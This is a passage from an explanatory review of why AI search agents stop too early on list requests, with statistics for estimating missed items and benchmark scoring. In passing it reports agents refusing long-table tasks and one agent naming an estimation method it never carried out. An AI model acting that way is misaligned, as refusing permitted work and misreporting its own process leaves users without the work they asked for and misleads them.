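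A language model simulates the search engine. Its results include a fact if the query asks for that fact alone, but are vague and useless if the query combines several. Each query can therefore reveal at most one fact. Because the facts are invented, the agent can't have remembered them, so the log shows exactly which ones it had when it answered.

When Chen and colleagues gave eight models all the facts, the models answered 67% to 91% of the questions correctly. When the models had to search, the best of them, MindWatcher 32B, found 34.9% of the facts and answered 38.56% of the questions correctly. The agents had up to 32 turns but used far fewer. Qwen3-32B made about 1.9 searches per question, both for questions that depended on five facts or fewer and for those that depended on 11 or more. At one fact per search, it could have found at most 17% of the facts behind the hardest questions,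 but it found only 2.2%.

A low score here can also come from bad queries, since broad ones do poorly on the simulated engine. In another condition, Chen and colleagues explained how to write queries that the engine would answer, and Qwen3-32B found 24.0% of the facts overall instead of 12.3%, but it still made only 2.6 searches on average. On the hardest questions, about three in ten of its searches returned a fact, and it stopped after fewer than three searches with most of its turns unused. It would very probably have found more by continuing, although Chen and colleagues did not restart it to check.

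The results for stronger agents are less clear. On the hardest questions, GPT-5 made about ten searches and only 8.3% of them returned a fact, so its queries were a bigger problem than its early stopping. In long runs, MindWatcher found almost nothing new after its sixteenth search. More searches of the same kind might therefore have added little for either agent, although Chen and colleagues conclude that both stop too soon.

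Neither study shows what the agent believed when it stopped. Ko and colleagues inferred this from the agent's written reasoning, which may leave things out, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure it. The agent could have known it had only half the facts and stopped anyway because its training rewarded quick answers. To test whether an agent misjudges its progress or stops for another reason, a developer could copy a run just before the agent answers and ask the copy what share of the items it has found. If the copy typically replies "all of them" when the true share is a third, the agent is misjudging its progress. If the copy gives a realistic estimate and the original run still stops, the agent is stopping for another reason.

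### Searching for what the model already believes

A model starts a search with a great deal of knowledge from its training. Asked for Korea's low-cost airlines, it can probably name several before it sends a query. If it then searches for each of those names, confirms them, and stops, it has checked those airlines carefully but never looked for any others.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of this habit. It gave agents a fixed collection of documents and traced the key information in each query back to where it first appeared. For every model examined, the key information in more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had read. The share exceeded 60% later in the search, when the agent had more results to draw on.

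The agents also made little use of what they found. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the agent mentioned that evidence within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model.

In a further test, every document that supported the right answer was removed, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. With no search tool, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With a search tool but no supporting documents, the average was 6.2%. The agents had apparently known some answers but abandoned them when they found no confirmation or when the remaining documents misled them.

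A follow-up test used 335 newly written questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. No model could answer even 2% of them from memory. On the older benchmark, BrowseComp, agents had settled many questions within a few turns. These short runs largely disappeared on the new questions, and the runs became longer. People solved about 30% of the questions in each set and took similar amounts of time, so the answers to the new questions were probably not much harder to find by searching.

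This suggests that agents stop sooner when they already suspect the answer. That is usually efficient for a question with one answer, and a query based on what the agent already knows may be a very good one. For example, an agent that suspects Aero K belongs on the list should look it up. Relying on suspicions becomes a problem only when the agent suspects just some of the items on the list and sends no query that could find the rest. *LiveBrowseComp* didn't test requests for lists, so it can't show how often this happens.

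A list that mixes old and new items would test whether an agent misses results because of its prior knowledge or because of how the search engine displays them. Half of the items could date from before the model's training and half from after it, with both halves equally easy to find in the search engine. If the agent omits mainly the new items, it is relying on prior knowledge to direct its search. If it omits whatever appeared below the first few results, regardless of age, the display is the better explanation.

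### Limits outside the model

A search may end because the agent stopped on its own, or because it reached a limit set by the product or filled its context window. The answer can look the same in each case, so developers who see only the final list may blame the model even when a limit ended the search.

The program that runs the model can also shorten results before the model reads them. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines 11,189 tool results from one deployed system, which shortened the 3,827 that were longer than 6,000 characters. In these shortened results, one piece of information reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls because it came late in the text, while another piece from the same results reached it in 99.3%. The model could not tell from the remaining text what had been removed.

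In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the program dropped the oldest turns when the text became too long for the model. An agent may then forget which items it has found or which queries it has already sent. Chen and colleagues don't say how much this affected their results.

Prompts can also make an agent more or less cautious. When Zhao and colleagues added a line telling older agents to do only what the user's words authorized, the share that acted even though the count of matching records was two fell from 54% to 9%. But the line also made agents hesitate when only one record matched. A product's instruction to answer quickly or briefly could plausibly cut a search short similarly, but none of these studies tested this.

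Limits during training may have a lasting effect. Jayadas and colleagues ended each training attempt after ten turns or 8,192 tokens, and early in training the agent often hit the token limit. Under two of their three rewards, an attempt without an answer earned nothing. Such a limit in effect penalizes long searches even when the reward includes no penalty for length, and a model could learn to answer long before reaching it. The habit might remain even if a product later gave the model a budget of 100 turns. This is only a conjecture, but one could test it by training the same model under a short and a long limit, then giving both versions the same large budget.

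### Which explanations have experimental support

The evidence is clearest for the effect of incomplete results, because Zhao and colleagues changed only the display and agents behaved very differently. However, their tasks involved only two records, and the newest models made no errors when the count was visible. For those models, the explanation applies mainly when the tool gives no warning or includes one only in a description.

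Experimental evidence also supports the view that agents misjudge what they have found. Showing an agent which conditions were still open improved its answers more than forcing it to continue did. MPW-Bench gives strong evidence that some models stop after two or three searches when they need many more, but it doesn't establish why.

Several training experiments show that agents can search too little when their rewards include a penalty for searching. Experiments have not yet established whether ordinary training on single answers also makes agents cut lists short. This is plausible and widely assumed, but the experiments so far have not tested it on lists, and their results conflict on the direction of the effect.

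Agents tend to search for what the model already believes, and this is well documented on questions with one answer. The evidence that this tendency affects when they stop comes from a comparison between two sets of questions. Its effect on questions that ask for a list is untested.

The reward explanation also concerns how agents learned to stop early, while the others concern what happens during a run. An agent might mistake a partial page for a complete one because its training never penalized that mistake. In that case, a clearer display and a better reward could each lengthen the search, so success with one fix would not rule out the other explanation.

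## What a short search misses and how to estimate it

Whatever causes an agent to stop, the number of searches it has made limits how much it can have found. Suppose each of its $q$ queries shows $k$ results, and each result names one valid item. The agent has then seen at most $qk$ items. If the full list has $N$ items, recall has a ceiling:

$$R \le \min\left(1, \frac{qk}{N}\right)$$

With ten results per query and 40 items on the list, recall can't exceed 25% after one query or 50% after two. The limit reaches 100% after four queries, but real searches stay well below these limits because some results are invalid and some items come up more than once.

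A short search can have higher recall when one result is a page that lists dozens of the items. If the agent opens a page that lists 30 of the 40, its recall can reach 75% after a single query. It usually has to open the page to get that many, because a snippet rarely has room for more than a few names, but agents open few of the pages they find.

A search can miss most of the correct items even when the limit on results is high enough to include them all. In *ScholarQuest*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,111 requests for computer science papers, each with 5 to 200 correct papers. They sent each request to several search engines and accepted up to 300 papers from each, enough to include every correct one. On average, Google Search found only 10.5% of the correct papers and Google Scholar found 9.6%. PaperScout, an agent that sends many queries and follows citations, did best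 on the full set of requests and found 35.2%.

### Prominent and obscure items

The ceiling treats all items as equally easy to find, but a large airline appears on far more web pages than a small one. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a query returns item $i$. If the queries are independent of one another, the chance that $t$ of them all miss the item is $(1-p_i)^t$. Expected recall is the average chance of having found each item at least once:

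$$E[R_t] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^t\right]$$

In this example, a list has 40 items. Each query has a 50% chance of returning each of the 10 prominent items and a 5% chance of returning each of the 30 obscure ones. The last column of the table shows recall if every item instead had a 16.25% chance, which gives the same expected number of items from the first query.

| Queries | Prominent items found (of 10) | Obscure items found (of 30) | Recall | Recall if all items were equally visible |
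|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 41% | 59% |
| 25 | 10.0 | 21.7 | 79% | 99% |
| 50 | 10.0 | 27.7 | 94% | 100% |

After five queries the agent has nearly all the prominent items and fewer than a quarter of the obscure ones. Its list would look good to a user who knows the field a little, because it includes the names that user would check for. The first query finds 6.5 items on average and the sixth adds only 1.3, although more than 23 are still missing. An agent that takes this drop as a sign that it is nearly finished will stop with less than half of the items. Finding 95% of the items takes 53 queries.

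*Don't Measure Once* (2026) estimates chances of this kind for brands by sending the same prompts to four AI search engines ten times each and counting how often the answers mention each brand. The analysis leaves out brands that never appeared. An item with a 5% chance would be absent from all ten runs about 60% of the time, so most items like the obscure ones above would be missing from such data.

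The formula also assumes that each query is an independent chance to find each item, which fails when queries resemble each other. Suppose an agent sends 25 queries, but they are five queries in five wordings each, and the wording doesn't change the results. Its expected recall is then 41%, the same as after five queries, instead of the 79% that the formula predicts for 25. If none of the agent's wordings would ever return an item, $p_i$ is zero for that item and more such queries won't find it. An agent can also do better than the formula predicts if it aims each query at a gap in its list.

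Agents vary greatly in how much their searches overlap. Pan and colleagues gave several language models the same two tools, one for searching and one for following citations, and tested them on 100 of the requests. DeepSeek-v4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol averaged similar numbers of tool calls per request, 60.6 and 64.3, but DeepSeek's calls turned up 463 different papers and GPT's turned up 1,095. DeepSeek found 35.7% of the correct papers and GPT found 64.8%. Repetitive queries may not explain the whole difference, because the models also followed the citations of different papers.

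### Why longer lists lose a larger share

Pan and colleagues grouped their 1,111 requests by the number of correct papers and compared the recall of three agents.

| Correct papers | Requests | PaSa | SPAR | PaperScout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–25 | 457 | 35.2% | 33.8% | 40.5% |
| 26–50 | 218 | 31.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% |
| 51–100 | 225 | 26.7% | 24.2% | 30.4% |
| 101–150 | 130 | 26.5% | 23.9% | 28.1% |
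| 151–200 | 81 | 23.5% | 20.5% | 27.8% |

At these rates, PaperScout would find about 6 papers out of 15 and about 49 out of 175. It found a smaller share when there were more papers to find, but still many more papers, so the agents did not simply stop after a fixed number of finds.

Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that broad requests are hard under a limited search budget. In the visibility model, a longer list lowers expected recall only if it lowers the papers' average chance of appearing in the search results. This could happen in two ways. The longer list may contain a larger share of obscure papers, or the results may have room for only a few of the listed papers, so that each addition lowers every paper's chance of appearing.

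Another possibility is that long lists belong to harder types of request, but that can't explain the whole decline in recall. Pan and colleagues distinguish four types, and the agents did much worse on requests that exclude something, such as papers on remote replication of data but not local replication. But when Pan and colleagues counted only the first 100 papers in each answer, PaperScout's recall fell within every type as the lists got longer. For requests about a particular method, it fell from 51.2% on the shortest lists to 34.4% on lists of 51 to 100 papers. On lists of more than 100, the limit of 100 papers itself lowers recall.

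The reference lists also came from searching. For each request, Pan and colleagues ran ten rewordings of it through three search services, followed citations for up to two steps, and had language models judge the papers. They acknowledge that this may have missed some relevant papers. If the missing papers are mostly obscure, the agents' true recall is lower than these figures.

### Estimating the total from overlap

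On the open web, the length of the full list is unknown, but an agent can estimate it from how often separate searches find the same items. Biologists estimate wild animal populations with the same method, called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one search finds 12 items, another finds 15, and 9 items appear in both. The second search found 9 of the first search's 12 items, or 75%. If those 12 are a fair sample of the full list, the second search found about 75% of everything. It found 15 items, so there should be about 20 in all. In general, if the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ items with $m$ in common, the estimate is

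$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 15}{9} = 20$$

Together the two searches found 18 different items, so about two are missing. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the formula to work by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. It credits Lawrence and Giles with first applying it to the web in 1998, when they used the overlap between six search engines to estimate how many pages there were to index. They already knew the main problem with the method, that search engines tend to find the same pages, which makes the estimate too low.

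The visibility model shows how large the error can be. If each search finds item $i$ with probability $p_i$, each finds $\sum p_i$ items on average, and they share $\sum p_i^2$. The estimate is then roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{\left(\sum p_i\right)^2}{\sum p_i^2} \le N$$

The two sides are equal only when every item has the same chance of being found. Suppose two agents search for the 40 items in the earlier example, each with five queries. Each finds 16.5 items on average, with 10.9 in common, so the estimate is about 25. Together they have found 22 items, which is 55% of the list, but the estimate implies 89%. The two searches are independent, so the error arises only because both are likely to find the same prominent items.

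Searches that avoid each other's results cause the opposite error. If the second agent sees the first one's list and looks for what is missing, their lists will share few items and the estimate will be too high. Searches of different specialist sources, such as a Korean register and an English travel site, can have the same effect.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, use the downward bias to set an upper limit on recall. If an item found by one agent is no less likely than other items to be found by another, as they assume, capture-recapture gives the smallest number of items that the agents could have missed. In their invented example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Each reviewer picks 30 of the accepted papers that neither of the others picks, each pair shares 6 that the third does not pick,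 and all three pick the other 12.

Among the papers the third reviewer did not pick, the first two reviewers each found 30 that the other missed, and both found another 6. This implies that all three missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, so recall is at most 120 out of 270, or 44%. It could be as low as 13%, because the experts have not read the other 800 papers, all of which might be acceptable. Since the method gives only an upper limit on recall, a high estimate is a poor reason to stop searching, though a low one is a good reason to continue.

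### What items found only once can show

When an agent has made several searches, the items that turned up only once carry most of the information about what it hasn't found. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this idea while breaking codes in the Second World War. Let $n$ be the total number of sightings, counting an item again each time it turns up, and let $f_1$ be the number of items seen exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sighting is a new item is

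$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The reasoning is that any of the $n$ sightings could have come last, and in $f_1$ of those cases the last sighting would have been of an item not seen before. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) notes that the estimate needs no assumption about how common each item is but varies a lot in small samples.

After five queries in the earlier example, the agent has made 32.5 sightings on average and has seen 7.7 items only once. The estimated chance that the next sighting is new is 24%, and the true chance is 20%. The estimate is fairly accurate but easy to misread. It implies that about 76% of sightings will be of familiar items, but the agent has found only 41% of the list. The familiar items are the prominent ones, so they account for most of what any query returns.

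The statistician Anne Chao's formula estimates the number of items. If the agent has found $S$ different items, $f_1$ of them once and $f_2$ of them twice, then

$$\hat{N} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

This version is called Chao1. Suppose the number of times each of the $N$ items turns up follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$. The expected numbers of items seen zero, one and two times are then $Ne^{-\lambda}$, $N\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $N\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}/2$. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first, which is the number of unseen items. When some items are more visible than others, the true number of unseen items is larger than this; *deriving the chao1 estimator for species richness* gives a short proof. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, therefore present the result as a lower bound.

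In the example, the true total is 40. Using the expected counts, Chao1 estimates about 24 items after five queries and about 39 after ten. Splitting the same ten queries into two searches of five and comparing the overlap gave only 25. Chao1 does better because, after ten queries, the prominent items have turned up many times and no longer affect $f_1$ or $f_2$.

The example makes the formula look more accurate than it would be in practice, partly because it uses average counts, while the counts in a real run are small and erratic. An agent that had found 22 items, 10 of them once, would estimate a total of 39 if it had seen 3 items twice, but 72 if it had seen only 1 item twice. The example also leaves out items that are very hard to find. If the list contained another 100 items, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing per query, the estimate after ten queries would rise only to about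 44, although the true total would be 140.

A related method, the Good-Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new items further searching will find. If the agent does $t$ times as much additional searching as it has already done, the prediction is $f_1 t - f_2 t^2 + f_3 t^3 - \dots$, where $f_k$ is the number of items seen exactly $k$ times. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that this works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that. When $t$ is greater than 1, the powers of $t$ grow quickly and magnify small errors in the counts.

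### Estimators applied to language models and agents

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models, though mostly to measure what a model can produce rather than what it can find on the web. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed variant of the Good-Toulmin estimator to predict how many theorems a model could list but has not yet. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Chao's formula and cautions that the estimate covers only what the chosen sampling method could eventually produce. The same limit applies to search. If an agent searches only in English, the formula can estimate how many more results further English queries would find, but not how many exist only on Korean pages.

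The test closest to a search agent's task is in *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling* (Qi, Qi and Wagh, 2026). Its system looks for companies that make semiconductor equipment. In each round, it fetches web pages, uses a language model to extract names from them, and chooses new pages to fill the gaps it finds. It was designed to stop once it had found an estimated 85% of the companies, or when a round added too little.

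After five rounds and 144 pages, the system had collected 664 names. It had seen 587 of them in only one round and 51 in two. The Chao1 estimate of the total was therefore 664 + 587² / (2 × 51), or about 4,042, so the system had found an estimated 16.4% of the names. As a check, Qi and colleagues compiled a list of 195 companies in the industry. The system had found 19 of them, or 9.7%.

Most of the list was missing, as the estimate indicated, but the estimate is less reliable than these two figures suggest. The 664 names include products, locations and branches of the industry, and only 127 were companies, so the two percentages measure different things. Merging companies that appeared under different names reduced the 127 to 115. Duplicates and extraction errors tend to appear only once, so they inflate $f_1$ and with it the estimated total. The estimate was also still rising, from 2,897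 after the second round to 3,379 after the fourth and 4,042 after the fifth. A curve that Qi and colleagues fitted to the same five rounds levels off at 1,136. Their stated 95% confidence interval for the Chao1 total, 469 to 1,035, can't be right, because it excludes their own estimate and starts below the number of names already found.

An agent may also fail to apply a method it was told to use. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to estimate how many different documents three overlapping sources held by reading only small samples and using capture-recapture. The agent named the method in its answer but never carried it out. It assumed a size for each source instead, and its total was roughly a tenth of the true figure, 1,505. It had already downloaded the document fingerprints it needed to measure the overlap.

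### How lawyers misjudged their own searches

Long before search agents, lawyers had to decide when they had found enough documents. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. IBM's STAIRS system could search the full text of the case files, which contained almost 40,000 documents and about 350,000 pages. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned these into queries. For each request, the lawyers judged the results and asked for more until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, the share they had said they needed.

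For 40 of the requests, Blair and Maron then estimated how much the lawyers had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the collection likely to contain additional relevant documents, and had the lawyers judge the samples without knowing where they came from. Average recall was 20%. This is an upper bound, because the estimate left out any relevant documents in the rest of the collection.

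The lawyers had good reason to be confident in what they saw, since 79% of the documents they received were relevant. But precision doesn't measure how many relevant documents a search missed. The lawyers recognized relevant documents very consistently when they saw them, but the collection was too large for them to notice from memory what was missing.

Most of the missing documents used different words from the search queries. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but people who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". When Blair and Maron looked for documents about "trap correction", they found that other documents called it "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system", its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and the people who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". They ran out of time after more than 40 hours and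 had no reason to think they had found every name.

In the visibility model, a query containing "accident" had almost no chance of returning a document that said only "difficulty", however often the paralegals varied the rest of the query. Adding words reduced the chance further, because STAIRS returned only documents that contained all of them. Blair and Maron calculated that a query with five required words would find less than 3% of the relevant documents, even if the searcher had a 70% chance of choosing each word and each relevant document had a 70% chance of containing it. Modern search engines also match by meaning and don't require every word, so the problem is probably less severe for search agents. Short queries may still help. In tests by Pan and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged three words per query and found more new papers per search than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged five.

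Later competitions showed that automatic systems could get much closer to complete recall under favorable conditions. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, held a Total Recall track in 2015 and 2016. A system submitted documents from a fixed collection one at a time, and a server immediately reported whether each was relevant. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) covers the second year, when each team also had to declare where it would have stopped. The table gives recall at that point for three automatic systems with different stopping rules.

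| Stopping rule | 290,000 emails of Jeb Bush | 2.1 million emails of two Illinois governors | 800,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: a fixed allowance of irrelevant documents | 94.5% | 94.9% | 92.7% |
| Knee | 94.9% | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Target | 92.6% | 96.0% | 93.4% |

The baseline system stopped when the irrelevant documents it had read exceeded 1,000 plus half the number of relevant ones. Two teams that used human searchers on the Bush emails stopped at about 74%.

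These results depended on correct verdicts, which no web agent receives, and on who made the judgments. When three other assessors judged a sample of the Bush emails, the best systems' recall was only around 70% when measured against any one of these assessors' judgments.

### Stopping rules for document review

The systems at TREC were examples of technology-assisted review, in which software ranks the documents by likely relevance, a person judges the top ones, and the software uses these judgments to rank the rest again. The person needs a rule for when to stop. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes the main rules and proposes another based on Chao's formula. The proposed rule performed well in simulations on several collections.

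The simplest rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant documents, often 50 or 200. Bron and colleagues note that this often gives low recall or saves little work. An agent that stops when its last few queries found nothing new follows a much weaker version of the rule. If each query has a chance $p$ of finding something new, the chance of $n$ empty queries in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies it to customer service agents. After 150 conversations with no new kind of situation, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of future conversations will contain one.

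The exact calculation is better for short runs. It shows that after three empty queries, the chance that the next one finds something new could still be as high as 63%. The rule also assumes that future queries will be like past ones, so its estimate doesn't apply to a query in another language. Pan and colleagues used a stricter rule when they checked the reference lists for 100 of their requests by hand. Researchers stopped only after a full round of new wordings and citation checks had found no more correct papers.

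Knee detection looks for the point where new finds become rare. Suppose a reviewer has read $t$ documents and found $r_t$ relevant ones, and the curve of finds bends most sharply after $i$ documents, when the reviewer had found $r_i$. The rule compares the rates before and after the bend:

$$\rho = \frac{r_i / i}{(r_t - r_i + 1)/(t - i)}$$

If the first 500 documents contained 150 relevant ones and the next 1,000 contained 4, $\rho$ is 60. The reviewer stops once they have read at least 1,000 documents and $\rho$ has reached a threshold. That threshold is 6 if they have found at least 150 relevant documents, and rises to 136 if they have found only 20.

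A web agent that opens three pages has no such curve. Even with more queries, a bend in the curve may show only that the agent has run out of prominent items, as happens after a few queries in the 40-item example. The rule also gives no estimate of recall, a disadvantage that *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) attributes to all rules of this type.

A reviewer can estimate how many relevant documents exist by first judging a control sample drawn at random from the whole collection. If 2 out of 100 are relevant and the collection has 40,000 documents, it should contain about 800 relevant ones, and the reviewer can stop after finding that many. But an estimate based on only 2 relevant documents is very rough. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) says the sample needs about 385 relevant documents to estimate recall to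 within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If 2% of documents are relevant, the reviewer would have to read more than 19,000 to find that many. This is why Blair and Maron sampled only from promising parts of their collection.

An agent on the open web can't draw such a sample, because it has no list of all web pages, and almost none of them would be relevant anyway. This matters because Chang and Zhang prove that, without assumptions about how the agents behave, the only way to establish their recall is to judge items they did not select. In the conference example, experts could read 192 of the 800 papers that no reviewer picked, and so estimate the number of missed papers to within 50. An agent could do something similar if its task had a closed collection, such as an official register of airlines, but then it could often check every entry instead of sampling.

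The target rule needs fewer judgments. The reviewer reads random documents until 10 of them are relevant, then starts the real search without telling the software about those 10. The search ends when it has found all of them again. If recall were only 70%, the chance of finding all 10 would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so finding them is good evidence that recall is higher. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calculates that 9 documents would be enough to support 70% recall with 95% confidence, and that 10 support slightly more than 74%. It also warns that a single wrong judgment among the 10 can have large consequences. The rule also requires a lot of random reading. At TREC, after reading as many Bush emails as there were relevant ones, the target system had found only 4% of the relevant emails, compared with 68% for the baseline.

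A user could imitate this rule on the web by writing down ten valid items in advance and checking whether the agent finds them all. But the guarantee holds only for a random sample, and people mostly know the prominent items. In the example with 40 items, if the user wrote down the ten prominent ones, an agent that sent five queries would find all ten about 73% of the time, with an average recall of 41%.

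## Measuring completeness when the full list is unknown

A user who writes down ten valid items before a search has a small reference list, but benchmark designers need a complete one to measure recall. People most need a search agent when nobody has the complete list. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* that if items are too scattered for agents to find them all, the people compiling the reference list will probably miss some too. In their pilot work, one annotator concluded that the virtual singer KAF had never hosted a radio show. Another found one short series, and a later audit found several series with many more episodes.

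### How an incomplete reference list distorts scores

Suppose 100 valid items exist and the annotators found only the 80 most prominent. The table shows how three agents would score if none of them listed an invalid item.

| What the agent lists | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 items | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The same 80 as the annotators | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
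| The 50 most prominent | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The most thorough agent falls to second place because the grader counts its 20 extra finds as mistakes. The agent that stopped at 50 gains ten points because it and the annotators tend to find the same items, so stopping early looks less harmful than it is. If the annotators had missed 20 items at random, that agent's F1 would be about 0.62.

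Benchmark designers have tried to avoid this problem by having people compile the lists carefully, by taking them from databases, or by hiding a few items that an agent can find only by searching widely.

### Lists compiled by people

WideSearch, the benchmark for large lists, contains 200 requests for tables, half in English and half in Chinese. One request is for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with its date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows.

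Wong and colleagues started from real user queries, which annotators rewrote as unambiguous requests. An annotator then searched exhaustively and compiled the table. Wong and colleagues dropped any task that a language model could complete from memory, or that took the annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages. They ran a commercial agent on each remaining task and had both experts and an automatic grader score its answer. If the two scores disagreed too much, they revised the task and its table. This check could reveal missing items, but only ones that the commercial agent found.

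In a study of 100 of the tasks, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task. Wong and colleagues chose only questions with stable answers that anyone could verify, which makes the tables more reliable but less representative of open-ended requests. For example, no one can establish how many suitable job vacancies exist today the way they can count Taylor Swift's concerts.

Wong and colleagues say that several people who check one another's work can complete nearly all the tables. Wu and colleagues doubt this, because annotators without specialist knowledge are likely to miss the same items. Capture-recapture is also weak when annotators miss the same items. Neither team estimates how many items the tables lack.

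The grader gives the answer zero if it isn't a valid table with the right columns. Otherwise, it matches the rows by one or more identifying columns, such as the concert date, and compares the cells. Wong and colleagues report three measures.

- Success means that the whole table matches the reference table.
- Row F1 counts a row as correct only if every cell in it is correct.
- Item F1 counts individual cells, so here an "item" is a cell and not an entry on the list.

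The table shows some of the 2025 results, averaged over four runs per task for the agents.

| Searcher | Success | Row F1 | Item F1 | Searches | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% | 20.7% | 41.3% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% | 31.7% | 57.9% | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 4.5% | 34.0% | 52.6% | 13.3 | 5.8 |
| OpenAI o3, as a team of agents | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% | 26.7 | 16.3 |
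| One person | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% | not reported | not reported |

These models are now old, so their scores don't show what current agents can do. The human figure is also rough. Ten people did two tasks each, with unlimited time and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. They completed 4 of the 20 tables correctly, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 6% to 44%.

### Strict success and partial credit

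Strict success is very hard on large tables. If each cell is correct with probability $a$, independently of the others, all $n$ cells are correct with probability $a^n$.

| Cells in the table | Success at 99% accuracy per cell | Success at 99.9% accuracy per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 2,665 (the concert table) | practically 0% | 7% |

The English tables have 939 cells on average and the Chinese ones 2,001. If errors were independent, even an agent that got 99% of cells right would almost never complete an average table. But people got a fifth of their tables perfect even though their item F1 was only 82.4%, which would be practically impossible if errors were spread evenly. Errors must therefore cluster in some tables, while others are easy to complete because one good source covers everything.

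The automatic grader also makes errors. It agreed with human experts on about 98% of the items. If its errors were independent, it would grade every cell of a 100-cell table correctly only 13% of the time. They probably cluster, for instance in columns where a venue has several names, but strict success is still much more sensitive to grading errors than F1 is.

Partial credit avoids the all-or-nothing result, but it counts missing entries and wrong details in the same score. Suppose the correct table has 100 concerts and five columns. None of these three answers counts as a success.

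| Answer | Row F1 | Item F1 | Share of concerts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 concerts, with every detail correct | 0.75 | 0.75 | 60% |
| All 100 concerts, with the venue wrong for 25 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 100% |
| All 100 concerts, with the venue wrong for all | 0 | 0.80 | 100% |

Only the first answer is missing any concerts, yet row F1 gives it the same score as the second answer and a much higher score than the third. Item F1 ranks the three more sensibly, but a score of 0.80 could still mean either missing concerts or wrong venues.

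Strict success is the right measure for a user who wants to use a table without checking it. Scoring only the columns that identify each row is better for studying whether agents stop too early. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a score, called column F1. Its 220 questions are harder versions of existing ones. In 135 of them, the agent must solve a puzzle to identify the subject of a WideSearch table before filling in the table. The reused tables keep any omissions the WideSearch annotators made.

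On column F1 and the other measures, an agent that recalls more of the answers can score better than one that searches longer. Without any search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a column F1 of 45.3% and an item F1 of 32.1% on these questions, so it must have recalled or guessed many of the entries. Wong and colleagues removed only the tasks that a model could complete from memory, so a model may still know much of a remaining table.

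An agent can score low on WideSearch for reasons other than stopping too early. Recall was clearly lower than precision in every part of the benchmark, so the agents left out more than they got wrong. Wong and colleagues read the logs and saw agents give up after one failed query and answer with what they had, but they didn't count these cases. They also describe agents that broke the request into too few queries, ran out of context, or refused because the table would be too long for one reply.

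Single agents opened between one and six pages on average, while people opened 44, which fits the idea that the agents' searches were too short. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the agents' search tool also returned summaries, and people opened some pages only to double-check a fact.

### Missing items and extra items

DeepSearchQA has 900 questions in 17 fields. It distinguishes answers that miss items from answers that add wrong ones, and it doesn't require large tables. Three reviewers checked the reference answers by researching each question without seeing the original answer. They compared results, resolved differences, and removed ambiguous questions.

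Gupta and colleagues sort answers into four classes. The examples below use the question about the QS university rankings, which has five correct answers.

| Class | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | All the correct items and nothing else | The five universities |
| Partially correct | Some of the correct items, with or without wrong ones | Harvard and Yale |
| Correct with extraneous answers | All the correct items and some wrong ones | The five universities and fifteen others |
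| Fully incorrect | No correct items | Only universities that fail a condition |

Gupta and colleagues call missing items under-retrieval and extra items over-retrieval. An agent that lists all eight planets of the Solar System and Pluto has over-retrieved, because Pluto belongs to a neighboring category, dwarf planets.

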